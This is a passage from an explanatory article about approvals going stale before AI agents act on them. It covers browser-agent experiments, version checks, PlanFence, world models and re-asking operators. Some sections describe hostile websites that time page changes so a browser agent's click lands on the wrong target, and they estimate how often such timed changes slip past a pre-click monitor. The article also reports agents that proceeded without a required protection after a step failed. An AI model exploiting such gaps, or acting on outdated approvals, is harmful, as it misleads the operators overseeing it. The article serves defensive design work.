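With only 100 tokens between updates, receiving the new states made little difference (0.57 against 0.54). The score rose to 0.90 when the researchers also increased the speed gradually during training. The experiment suggests that developers can train agents to cope with a changing world, although a 4-billion-parameter model playing Snake is very different from a warehouse planner.

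Confirmation by a person adds a much longer delay. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes human review as lengthening the same gap between check and effect. The two delays can overlap. A browser agent may take a new screenshot seconds before each click, while the operator's approval is hours old. The new screenshot guards against acting on an outdated approval only if the agent compares it with what the operator approved.

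### Ten browser agents on fourteen pages

Jiang and colleagues start with an example from the Forbes home page. The agent decides to click a link to continue reading. A moment later, as the page finishes loading normally, an advertisement appears and covers part of the link. The click can then land on the advertisement and take the agent to another site, even though nobody has attacked it.

A hostile site can exploit the same gap by scheduling a plausible change, such as a subscription box that appears where the "Continue reading" button was. Its owner doesn't need to break into the agent or slip it any instructions, and the page would look ordinary to a human visitor.

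To test both situations, the researchers built nine pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five real sites that change on their own. They sorted the changes into three kinds.

| Kind of change | Built pages | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers a link; a carousel moves on to another advertisement; a late advertisement pushes an item down | Carousels on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
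| Data | A ticket price or a bid rises from $500 to $700, over a $600 limit; a rising share price drops; an item sells out | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap; a shared Google Sheet | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) runs out of time | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven of the ten open-source agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood all five layout changes but failed in the other nine cases.

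These three agents differed from the rest more in how they acted than in what they saw. Agents that click on screen coordinates hit whatever is at that point when the click arrives. The three successful agents act on page elements instead, for example by telling the browser to press a particular button, so the button can move without causing an error. If the button has disappeared, the action usually fails, which is much better than pressing something else. Midscene, another of the agents, also receives a structured description of the page, but it clicks on coordinates and failed every layout test.

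Acting on elements did not help with the other two kinds of change. The "Buy" button is the same element whether the price is $500 or $700, and a planner can enter an expired code in a password field as easily as a valid one.

These results show that the agents had no protection, but not how often they would go wrong in daily use. On the built pages, the researchers scheduled the change to fall within the agent's planning time. Two of the real cases were also rather strict, because the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin and failed if the price had changed by the time it answered. Those prices change every few seconds, so a person reading one aloud might fail too. Reporting an outdated price is also a much less serious mistake than buying at one.

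### A check just before the click

Jiang and colleagues address this problem by monitoring the page while the model reasons. When the agent takes its snapshot, the system starts two monitors built into browsers. One records elements that appear or disappear, changed text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as a link's destination or whether a button works. The other records elements that change size, which can reveal a shift in the layout. Just before the action, the system checks both records. If both are empty, it carries out the action; otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

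A sample agent from OpenAI failed in all 14 cases without this check and in none with it. Each case was run ten times and counted as a failure if even one run went wrong. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because the agent still acted on an old snapshot.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It also left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last look at the records and the click, compared with roughly ten seconds before. To exploit this gap, a hostile site has to guess when it will occur. Suppose the agent's planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds. The best-timed single change then falls into the gap with probability

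w / (b − a),

provided that w is shorter than b − a. For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this is 0.13/5, or 2.6 per cent. In practice the attacks did even worse. Changes timed at exactly 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials and changes at random times in 3 of 1,000, perhaps because real planning times varied more than the model assumed. Removing the gap altogether would take a new browser function that tests a condition and clicks in a single step, which Jiang and colleagues propose.

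The drop from 14 failures to none shows that the check prevents mistakes, but not that the agent completes its tasks. An agent that needs ten seconds to enter a password valid for five will never log in, even if the check always stops it from submitting an expired one. The check also reacts to harmless changes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements can cause needless interruptions, but they did not measure how many. On a page that updates a price every five seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds would have to cancel every action.

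Some relevant changes don't appear on the page. If a server cancels a password without updating the page, both records stay empty and the agent submits the cancelled password. Xu found a similar limit in checks that compare screenshots, which missed almost every change that didn't visibly alter the screen.

### That crate, or whatever stands by the door

Agents that click on coordinates have the same weakness as the robot that stored a place on the floor. But an identifier, such as B17, is the wrong thing for a planner to store if the operator only wanted the space by the door cleared.

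Browser-automation tools offer both kinds of binding. Playwright's documentation page *ElementHandle* contrasts a handle, which points to one particular element, with a locator, which stores the rule for finding an element. A handle is like the label B17, and a locator is like "the crate on the left of the door".

Playwright recommends locators for nearly all purposes because web pages reuse their elements. An element that displayed one item may later display another, but the handle still points to it, so a program that meant to delete the first item could delete the second. The warehouse equivalent is a worker who empties B17, refills it with something else and leaves the label on. A locator finds the right item again if its rule uses the item's name, but not if the rule is "the third button in the list" and somebody has sorted the list.

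Neither kind of binding is therefore safe in general, as a few variations on the crate story show.

| What happens after the "yes" | What the operator wanted | Robot looks for B17 | Robot takes the crate on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker swaps the crates | That crate | Correct | Wrong crate |
| A worker swaps the crates | A clear space on the left | Fetches B17 from the right and leaves the space blocked | Correct |
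| A worker takes B17 away and puts nothing in its place | That crate | Has to search or ask | Finds nothing and has to ask |
| A worker takes B17 away and puts B50 in its place | That crate | Has to search or ask | Takes B50 |
| A worker moves the label B17 to the other crate | The crate it was on | Wrong crate | Correct |
| A worker fills B17 with solvents | A crate of packing paper | Takes the solvents | Takes the solvents |

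A planner could store both the crate's position and its label, and act only when they agree. If the crate on the left carries the label B17, the robot lifts it. Otherwise, the planner asks the operator. This would catch the swap, the replacement with B50 and the moved label, but the planner would ask a needless question whenever the two disagreed and only one mattered to the operator. It could avoid some of these questions by asking at 9:00 whether the operator needs that crate or the space.

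Existing software may show the operator one binding and act on another. Glama's *browser_click*, a directory entry for the tool agents use to click through Playwright, lists an optional readable description, used to obtain permission, and a separate field for the exact target of the click. In an example from Playwright's *Snapshots*, the target for the checkbox beside "Buy groceries" is e10 and the target for the one beside "Water flowers" is e14. An agent could get the operator's permission to tick "Buy groceries" and then send the click to e14, the checkbox beside "Water flowers".

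### When the target stays and its value changes

Both bindings fail in the last row of the crate table, where the right crate is in the right place with the wrong contents. Whether the formal condition covers this case depends on what counts as the binding. If Bind(a, s) is only the crate, it is B17 at both confirmation and execution, so the condition is met. Likewise, if the action in the ticket example is "press Buy", the condition is met because the target is the same button at both prices.

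Jiang and colleagues' definition mentions values as well as elements, which is necessary because data changes in four of the nine cases they built. When a price can change, for example, the action has to be defined as "buy this ticket at $500", which has no valid counterpart once the price is $700. To handle expiry, the binding also has to include whether a value is still valid, because a one-time password has the same digits after it expires.

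One way to include values is to record everything the decision relied on. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The claim and the claimant are still the same, but if the approval includes the amount and the $5,000 limit, the new estimate makes it invalid. A change in the limit would also make it invalid.

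The record sometimes has to include what was absent. In another example, a senior underwriter approves an insurance policy after reviewing three exceptions to the company's guidelines, and then an inspector reports a fourth. The first three have not changed, but the approval no longer fits because it relied on there being no others.

The relevant value may also lie outside the target. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, two operations with separate targets draw on one team's budget. Each passes its check against the same figure of 9 credits, both go ahead, and spending reaches 11. In the warehouse, two operators could each confirm a crate for the last free place in bay 3. Both would have confirmed the right crate, but the second robot to arrive would have nowhere to put its crate.

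If every change in a recorded value cancelled the confirmation, operators would have to confirm the same thing over and over. A ticket that goes from $500 to $510, for example, is still under the operator's $600 limit. If the operator has stated a condition, such as "at most $600", it is better to store that than the price. In the crate example, nobody asked at 9:01 what B17 contained, so the planner would have had to guess that the contents mattered.

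### How long a confirmation lasts

A simple model shows how quickly delay uses up a confirmation. Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and that a single one makes the confirmation wrong. If λ is one change per ten minutes, the chance of a change in any given second is about 1 in 600. For the confirmation to survive five minutes, 300 such seconds must pass without a change, which has a probability of (599/600)^300, or about 61 per cent. In general, the probability of surviving a delay Δ is

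e^(−λΔ).

The table applies this to some of the delays above, always with one relevant change per ten minutes on average. The rate is invented.

| Delay | Example | Probability that the confirmation still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 seconds | The gap left by Jiang and colleagues' check | 99.98% |
| 6.5 seconds | The average gap that Xu measured | 98.9% |
| 30 seconds | A quick start after the operator's answer | 95% |
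| 5 minutes | From the "yes" at 9:01 to the lift at 9:06 | 61% |
| 1 hour | An approval given before lunch | 0.2% |

The formula also implies that the planner would have to act within about six seconds to be 99 per cent sure that the confirmation still holds. The agent in Xu's test took longer than that, on average, just to decide on a click.

The rate λ depends on what the operator confirmed. Workers may move crates around the door every ten minutes but change a label only once a year. A confirmation of "the crate on the left" would then become outdated much sooner than a confirmation of "B17". Rates also add up, so if a plan depends on ten objects and each changes once every 100 minutes on average, one of them changes every ten minutes on average.

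Using the average delay can understate how many plans are still valid when they start. Suppose half of all confirmed plans start after 30 seconds and half after half an hour, for an average of about 15 minutes. With one change per ten minutes, the formula gives 22 per cent still valid at that average. But 95 per cent of the quick plans and 5 per cent of the slow ones would still be valid, or about half of all plans. It would help designers to look at the slow plans separately, because they account for almost all the outdated confirmations.

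The model makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that changes are equally likely at any moment, but a warehouse may be quiet until a lorry arrives and then have twenty crates being moved. People running a hostile site deliberately break this assumption by choosing when to make changes. The second is that a confirmation stays wrong once it becomes wrong, but if the worker swaps the crates at 9:04 and back at 9:05, the robot lifts the right one.

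Allowing for changes back makes a large difference over long delays. Let μ be the rate at which a wrong confirmation becomes right again. The probability that it is wrong after a delay Δ is then

λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)Δ)).

If both rates are one per ten minutes, the confirmation is wrong 32 per cent of the time after five minutes, compared with 39 per cent in the simple model. After an hour it is wrong half the time instead of almost always. In Bhadane and colleagues' system, an approval invalidated by a change stays invalid even if the old value returns. That would be unnecessarily strict for the two crates, but if a supplier's bank details changed and then changed back before a payment, someone should find out why.

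### Approvals outdated by the system's own operation

In the crate story, a worker causes the change, but a system's own actions can also make an approval out of date. While the planner waits for the operator's answer about B17, it might fill bay 3 with other crates.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured this effect in simulations of five self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their own settings. One, DeltaIoT, is a wireless sensor network that changes how its links communicate when there is interference. The researchers envision a language model approving each adjustment before it takes effect, while the network keeps running.

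The study recorded each simulation and checked each proposed action twice against a fixed rule, once in the state where the system proposed it and once in a later state. In DeltaIoT, the rule allowed an action only if packet loss, the share of messages that go missing, was no more than 10 per cent. The study measured delay in simulator steps, so a system that updates every quarter of a second and waits two seconds for approval acts eight steps late.

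| System | Approvals that had expired after eight steps |
|---|---|
| SimTune, which tunes a simulator of cloud and local computing | 24.7% |
| DeltaIoT, the sensor network | 24.0% |
| mRUBiS, an online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% |
| SWITCH, which changes between image-recognition models | 6.8% |
| SimDex, which distributes jobs among servers | 3.4% |

These approvals were all correct at the time of the check, and nobody interfered with the systems. The length of time that eight steps represent varies by simulator, so the table doesn't show which systems change faster. But it does show that no single expiry time, counted in steps, would suit them all.

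The survival formula is a rather poor fit for how these verdicts changed over time. Shraga and colleagues also counted how often the rule's verdict differed between the two states, whether from acceptable to unacceptable or the reverse. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, it differed in nearly 48 per cent of cases after one step and hardly more often after eight. If 48 per cent of the remaining verdicts had changed for good at each step, over 99 per cent would have changed after eight. In mRUBiS, the figure rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight, but the formula predicts 76 per cent.

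The most likely explanation is that many verdicts changed back, since the comparison covers only the first and last states. Shraga and colleagues say the curves alone can't establish the cause, and the rule each simulation used may also play a part. Still, the shape of the curve matters to anyone trying to speed up approvals. Cutting the delay from eight steps to one would roughly halve the number of changed verdicts in mRUBiS but barely reduce it in DeltaIoT, where the designers would have to get the delay below one step or check again before acting.

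Language models acting as approvers had the same problem. Shraga and colleagues had four models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini, judge actions in DeltaIoT. Eight steps later, between 11.5 and 36.8 per cent of the approved actions were unacceptable, depending on the model. Some of these approvals were probably wrong from the start, so the figures overstate the effect of delay.

Their remedy gives each approval its own expiry time, based on how close the system is to breaking the rule and how fast it has been changing:

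expiry time in steps = distance to the limit / average recent change per step.

For example, if packet loss is 4 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent and packet loss has been changing by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts six steps. An action that arrives after eight steps would be too late, and the system would use a fallback instead. If packet loss had been changing by only half a point per step, the approval would last 12 steps and the action would go ahead.

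With this rule, between 0 and 1.8 per cent of approvals expired before use, down from a range of 3.4 to 24.7 per cent. Any system can reach zero by refusing to act, so Shraga and colleagues also compared how well DeltaIoT performed. Its average reward was −960 both with the rule and without any expiry, but −1,200 with a fixed time limit for all approvals. The expiry rule therefore seems to have refused the right actions, at least in DeltaIoT, the only system where they checked. The test was favourable because the fixed rule, rather than a language model, gave the approvals, and the expiry time used a measurement closely tied to the one that decided whether an action was acceptable.

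The method suits quantities that drift towards a limit, such as packet loss, a budget or a battery's charge. It would not have helped with the crates, because the change from B17 to B42 was abrupt. At 9:03 there was no shrinking margin to measure, and a minute later the confirmation was wrong.

Shraga and colleagues point out that a fallback of doing nothing, or holding the previous setting, is not automatically safe. If a robot's approval expires while it is carrying a crate through a doorway, it can't simply stop there.

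## Keeping a confirmation valid until the plan runs

At 9:06 the robot could have read the label on the crate in front of it and compared it with the label the operator had confirmed. Most safeguards against stale confirmations use some version of this comparison. They differ in what the planner must store when the operator confirms, what it checks before acting, and which changes they fail to catch.

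| Safeguard | What the planner needs | Test | If the test fails | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional execution | The version number of the confirmed record | Is it still that version? | The system holding the record refuses the change | Changes that never reach the record |
| Joining check and use | A condition fixed in advance | Does it hold now, as the action starts? | The action does not start | Problems that only somebody's judgement could spot |
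| Tracing a plan to its inputs | Links from the plan to the data behind it | Does the plan rest on the current data? | The planner makes a new plan or stops | Inputs that nobody declared |
| Tracking an object's identity | A lasting name and past positions | Is this the named object? | The planner searches or asks | A swap of two lookalikes |
| Looking again | The time of the last observation | Is that observation too old? | The planner looks before it acts | A change since a recent look |

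### A version number that travels with the confirmation

Suppose an operator wants an agent to cancel order 88. The agent reads the order, which is at version 7, and shows it to the operator, who confirms. Meanwhile, a colleague adds an item, which creates version 8. If the agent sends its cancellation with the condition "only if this is still version 7", the server rejects it.

Under the web's HTTP standard, a server can give each version of a record an entity tag, and a program can send that tag back in an If-Match header when it asks to change the record. If the tag no longer matches the current version, the server rejects the request with the error code 412, "precondition failed". Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from a written description, applies the same idea to a whole plan. An operator can save a plan, review it and run it later, but Terraform will not run it if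 its own record of the infrastructure has changed since it made the plan.

Database programmers call this approach optimistic concurrency control, and H. T. Kung and John Robinson described it in 1981. It is called optimistic because nobody locks the record in the meantime. A lock would also keep the confirmation valid, but nobody else could change the order until the operator answered, however long that took.

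With conditional execution, the system that holds the record can compare the versions and make the change in one step, so the record can't change between the check and the update. Monitoring a page before each click, by contrast, left a gap of about 0.13 seconds.

The version number has to be the one the operator saw. Programs normally retry after an error, so one that receives a 412 error can easily fetch version 8 and try again with the new number. The server will then accept the cancellation, although the operator has never seen the added item.

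A version number can also be too broad. If it covers the whole order, a colleague who corrects a spelling mistake in the delivery notes will block the cancellation. Separate version numbers for the items, the price and the notes would prevent this, but somebody has to decide which ones the confirmation depends on.

Changes outside the record are a more serious problem. If somebody deletes a server through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's record stays the same, so Terraform will still accept the saved plan, even though one of its steps may fail or do something the operator did not expect. Crates have no version numbers, and the label B17 stays the same when a worker refills the crate.

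### Joining the check to the action

Many of the tools that agents use offer no such condition, so an agent reads a record with one call and acts on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how common this pattern is. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments, and removed those that tested malicious instructions or had only one tool call. They labelled 56 of the remaining 66 tasks vulnerable, meaning that one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. The benchmark shows that such gaps are common in agents' everyday work, but not how often anything changes during them.

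Lilienthal and Hong tested three remedies, with GPT-4o as the agent's main model. The first rewrites the user's request before the agent plans, for example by telling the agent to check again immediately before acting. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, though it made none of the safe plans vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the gain was small because the requests were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan.

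Their second remedy is a monitor that watches the agent's tool calls. GPT-4o first read the descriptions of all the tools and marked every ordered pair that could form a risky check and use. When the agent is about to complete such a pair, the monitor stops the call and alerts the user. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable tasks when given AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14 per cent when given the agent's own sequences of calls. A tool's description gives little information about what a particular task depends on. For example, sending an email after reading a calendar is risky if the email offers somebody a free hour, but not if it only thanks them for coming.

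The third remedy combines two tools into one, so the agent no longer stops to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the Slack environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. This is the most convincing of the three results, although another program can still change a record in that time.

With all three remedies together, the share of executed tasks with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the hand count, which found vulnerable plans in about four fifths of the tasks. They probably come from the monitor, which detected only 14 per cent of the vulnerable sequences. At that rate, it would flag about eight of the 55 vulnerable tasks, or 12 per cent of all 66. If so, the improvement amounts to about three fewer tasks in which the monitor detected a vulnerability.

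Fusing also limits what the check can test. The agent can't think about what the check has found, so the condition has to be simple enough to write down in advance. "Delete this file if nobody has edited it since 9:01" works well, but "Delete this file if it no longer looks important" doesn't, because a model has to read the file and judge it. An operator's review can't go inside a fused tool either, but the operator can take time to confirm the condition beforehand, and the tool can test it at the last moment. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be a scanner on the gripper that reads the label as the gripper closes and stops it if the label is not B17.

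### Current data and an outdated plan

An agent can read current data and still follow a plan made from older data. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a shipment from version 3 of a customer's requirement and stores the plan. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the order. A test for outdated data does not catch the error, because both items are the latest versions.

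The same could happen with the crates. Even if a camera updates the world model after the swap, a robot that simply carries out the stored step "lift the crate on the left of the door" will still lift B42.

Chen and colleagues built PlanFence to catch this. For each input that matters to an action, it compares the version the plan was based on, the version the executing agent has, and the version the input's owner (the program responsible for it) has now. The action goes ahead only if all three match.

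| Situation | Behind the plan | Held by the agent | Held by the owner | What PlanFence does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 3 | 3 | 3 | Lets the action run |
| The agent's data is current, but the plan is old | 3 | 4 | 4 | Requests a new plan |
| Both the data and the plan are old | 3 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4 and requests a new plan |
| The plan is current, but the agent's data is old | 4 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4 and requests a new plan |

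The application stores links from each plan to the exact records used to make it, and PlanFence uses these links to find the version behind the plan. A plan may rest on a review that rests on the requirement, so PlanFence follows the links back until it reaches the first version of each declared input. If a record is missing, or two branches lead to different versions of the same input, it blocks the action. Fetching new data adds records but doesn't change the old links, so it can't hide that the plan is out of date. After a mismatch, the agents can replan once. If the new plan also fails the test, PlanFence blocks the action.

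Chen and colleagues first looked at 30 workflows that ran without any such test. In 28 of them, the plan came from the first version of the requirement. In 15 of those 28, the executing agent held the revised requirement and still issued the wrong action. Only three of the 30 agents held an outdated copy, so poor access to data was not the main problem. But they defined their measure of an outdated plan after inspecting these runs, and they treat the result only as a reason to investigate further.

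S-Bus, an existing checking tool, records which versions an agent has read during a session. In a controlled test, it detected a changed requirement in all 30 trials when the same session made the plan and carried it out. When a different session carried out the plan, S-Bus detected the change in none of the trials, because that session had read only the new requirement. Once Chen and colleagues supplied the versions that the first session had used, S-Bus again detected the change in all 30. PlanFence recovered those versions from the plan's own links and detected the change in all 29 trials that started properly.

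The program that collects the operator's confirmation is often not the one that carries out the plan. If the operator confirms B17 in a chat window and a separate program drives the robot, the second program needs a record of which picture and label the operator saw. A note reading "confirmed at 9:01" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify what to compare.

In a further test, five copies of a Qwen model shared the work in each of 30 runs, and the requirement changed once after planning. All 30 tasks succeeded with PlanFence, but none did when the system checked only for outdated data. The comparison is uneven because the agent in the second version fetched the new requirement only after choosing its action. In another version, the agent fetched the requirement first and chose correctly in 28 of 30 runs, so a capable model can apparently often detect that an old plan no longer fits. All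 30 tasks in this version still failed, because an agent acting as auditor was working from old data and reversed the correct actions.

PlanFence can test only the inputs that designers declare. If nobody declares the contents of the crates as an input, PlanFence won't detect a change in them. Declaring everything is safe but causes more replanning and more blocked actions. A plan made from current data can still be a bad one. Two of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong even though the requirements had not changed. In the 30 successful live runs, the auditor also carried out 10 redundant actions on current data, which is the kind of repetition that EffectMatch's one-use approval is meant to prevent.

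Over emulated mobile connections, PlanFence added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent took 52 milliseconds when changes were rare, but 1,196 when they were frequent. Announcements are therefore the better choice when the data changes no more than about once per action.

### Keeping track of an object that moves

A planner can look up the current version of an order in a database, but it has to keep its own record of where a crate is in a warehouse, unless somebody has fitted the crate with a tracker. This is true even when the robot moves the crate.

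Quartey's *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) presents Realm, a world model developed with George Konidaris for robots that carry out one instruction after another. In its test, the first instruction is to take a blue ball from under a garden table and leave it beside a conifer. The second is to collect the ball beside the conifer and put it on the table. A robot still using the original map would look for the ball under the table, even though it had already moved the ball to the conifer.

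Realm stores the garden as about six million small coloured blobs in three-dimensional space, which software can use to draw a realistic picture from any angle. It assigns 254 of these blobs to the ball and gives the ball a permanent name. This assignment has to be accurate. An earlier method assigned the ball 724 blobs, including bits of the table and the ground, which would have moved to the conifer with the ball.

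After planning the first task, Realm moves the ball's blobs to the planned release point. It then uses pictures of the new scene to fill in what the ball had been hiding and to adjust how everything looks. Finally, it checks the result and makes it the current world. For the second instruction, Realm rebuilds its list of objects and its map of obstacles from this new world, while the ball keeps its name. Realm also keeps every earlier version of the scene, which a planner needs to interpret an answer about an older picture.

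When Realm looked again, it found the ball 1.9 centimetres from the predicted position and 3.7 metres from the old one. No robot moved the ball; Quartey simulated the movements, and an image generator added the ball to the "after" pictures at the predicted position. The test therefore shows only that Realm keeps its records consistent from one instruction to the next. As Quartey acknowledges, a real robot would need new observations to correct the prediction if its grasp failed, the ball slipped or something else changed the scene.

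Realm might also mistake one crate for another. It matches a newly detected object to a stored name by checking whether the object is near the expected position. If a worker swaps B17 with another blue crate, the other crate would be in B17's expected position, so Realm would probably call it B17. Only something that differs between the crates, such as the label, could reveal the swap.

Another approach is to limit how long the planner relies on an observation. *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns annotated videos of people cooking into simulated kitchens. The simulator holds the true state of the kitchen, while the agent keeps its own record of where each object is, how confident it is in that location and when it last observed the object. If the plan needs an object that the agent hasn't observed within a set number of steps, the agent goes to look at it, and a language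 model then revises the rest of the plan. If the object is gone, the agent lowers its confidence in the record but doesn't delete it, because the object may be in a part of the kitchen that the agent hasn't visited.

A single age limit for all confirmed facts would work badly in a warehouse. At the rates assumed for the survival formula, 95 per cent confidence means that a planner must recheck a crate's position after about 30 seconds but can go more than two weeks without rechecking a label that changes once a year.

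Age is also the wrong test when the agent already has the right information but doesn't use it. In one run, the agent took a kettle from a cupboard to the sink, filled it, and correctly recorded that it was in the sink. A few steps later, the agent tried to take the kettle out of the cupboard because its plan relied on an older memory entry. Looking at the kettle again would only have confirmed what was already in the record. The agent needed a test like PlanFence's, which would have compared the plan with the record.

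It is unclear whether keeping such records helps agents complete more tasks. In the first version of the study, agents with fuller memory completed somewhat more tasks than those with simpler memory, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a rewritten version from October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that an agent that kept its record from one step to the next made 90 per cent fewer visual queries. The share of its actions that the simulator accepted rose by about four percentage points, but they detected no gain in completed tasks.

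Making fewer visual queries is clearly beneficial in these kitchens, where things change only through the agent's own actions and the processes they start. In a warehouse where other people move things, some of the skipped queries would have been the planner's only chance to detect that an object had been swapped. The study did not test the age limit under those conditions.

### Continue, replan or ask again

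A failed test shows that something has changed, but not whether the operator would care. The planner can carry on, change the plan without asking, or check with the operator. Many changes affect only how the planner does the job, so asking every time, though cautious, would often be unnecessary.

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a robot that serves food to a vegetarian. The robot has recorded a carrot under a pink cover, but it might find meat there instead. It then has to correct the record, and the software sends the plan back if the language model leaves out this correction. The robot also has to change its plan while keeping to the user's diet. It can look for another vegetable without asking if the user only asked for food, but if the user asked for that particular carrot, choosing something else would change what the user had agreed to.

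This suggests allowing the planner to proceed without asking only if it will still act on the confirmed target, the effects are still within what the operator approved, and every condition the operator stated still holds. When all three are true, the planner continues with the existing steps if they still work. Otherwise, it makes new ones and tells the operator afterwards. If any of the three is false, or the planner can't verify them all, it asks before acting.

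| Change after the "yes" | Target | Effects | Stated condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker sweeps the floor | Same | As approved | None | Continue |
| A pallet blocks the route to bay 3 | Same | As approved | None | Find another route |
| A worker swaps the crates, and the operator had asked for B17 itself | Same | As approved | None | Find B17 and adjust the plan |
| A worker swaps the crates, and the operator may only have wanted the space cleared | Unclear | Unclear | None | Ask |
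| Bay 3 is full, but bay 4 is free | Same | Different | None | Ask |
| A ticket goes from $500 to $510 | Same | As approved | Within the $600 limit | Continue |
| The ticket goes to $700 | Same | Different | Broken | Ask |
| Archiving an account would now also close a new invoice | Same | Different | None | Ask |

The rule is stricter than PlanFence, which lets the agents make and run a new plan without involving a person. If the new plan replaces a shipment with a cancellation, it may be correct, but the operator approved the shipment and would presumably want to know that it isn't coming.

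Replanning without asking is risky if the new plan drops something the old one guaranteed. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a protective step failed, agents continued without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs. The paper therefore recommends testing the conditions again just before the action takes effect. To support this, the planner should store the target, the approved effects and the stated conditions separately from the steps, so that any new steps must pass the same test.

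If the planner does have to ask again, it should state what has changed, for example, "B17 is now on the right of the door, and B42 is on the left. Should I take B17, or clear the left side?" The answer also settles whether the operator wanted the crate moved or the space cleared, which nobody had asked at 9:00. If the planner just repeats "Move B17 to bay 3?", the operator may assume that the first answer got lost and say yes again.

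The main objection to asking the operator to confirm again is that most alarms may be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 confirmations have become wrong by the time the plan runs. A sensitive test catches 19 of them but also raises an alarm for 10 per cent of the other 980. The operator then receives 117 questions, and only about one in six concerns a real problem. A narrower test, limited to the things the confirmation depended on, might catch only 17 but raise an alarm for 1 per cent of the rest. The operator would then receive about 27 questions, most of them about real problems.

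The sensitive test detects more real problems, but operators who receive mostly needless questions may stop reading them, as happened with the users who turned on automatic approval to escape hundreds of prompts. If operators approve half of the real problems without looking, they stop only nine or ten mistakes with the sensitive test. With the narrower test, they stop all 17 it detects, as long as they still read its questions. All these numbers are invented, but they show why designers should count the mistakes people stop as well as the changes a test detects. For borderline changes, the planner can use the same rule as for a first question, but give more weight to the interruption because the operator has moved on to other work.

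A new answer can also become outdated before the planner acts on it. If something relevant changes every ten minutes and each reply takes five minutes, the planner needs about 1.6 rounds on average to get an answer that still holds. If each reply takes an hour, it needs about 400 rounds, so in practice it never gets a valid answer. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem with replanning. When making a new plan took two seconds and its inputs changed twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. When unrelated data changed just as often, all 30 trials succeeded.

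Asking faster only partly solves the problem. The planner can also ask for a confirmation that covers more states of the world, such as "B17, wherever it is" or "any ticket up to $600", so that fewer changes invalidate it. Or it can prevent some changes for a while by reserving the ticket or asking the workers to leave the two crates alone. A reservation inconveniences other people, but one that lasts a few minutes may be less trouble than another round of questions.

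Some changes don't trigger any test. If the planner can't run a test because a scanner is broken or a database doesn't respond, it should treat the result as unclear and ask the operator. A test that runs normally but passes because it measures the wrong thing is harder to deal with. Designers can add more tests, but each one brings its own false alarms. Where an action allows it, they can also make the first step reversible. For example, an agent can move a file to a recycle bin and delete it a week later, which gives the operator time to notice a mistake that the tests missed.

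The crates offer fewer options. If a worker has filled B17 with solvents, the robot might detect the extra weight when it lifts the crate, but only if somebody recorded its weight beforehand.
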